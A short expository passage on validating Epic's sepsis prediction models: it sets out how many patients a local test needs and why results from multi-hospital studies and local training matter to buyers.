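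Local tests are slow at small hospitals. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 patients with sepsis, or 4,600 encounters if 2% involve sepsis. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues together saw 102 cases in five and a half months. A hospital also can't silently test every product, so results from elsewhere help it decide which ones to try. The nine-hospital study of Epic's first model would have given most buyers enough warning.

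All four health systems had trained Epic's second version on local records, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without that step. Their results support training Epic's design on local records and then checking it. A hospital that installs the model without local training has no comparable evidence that it will work.
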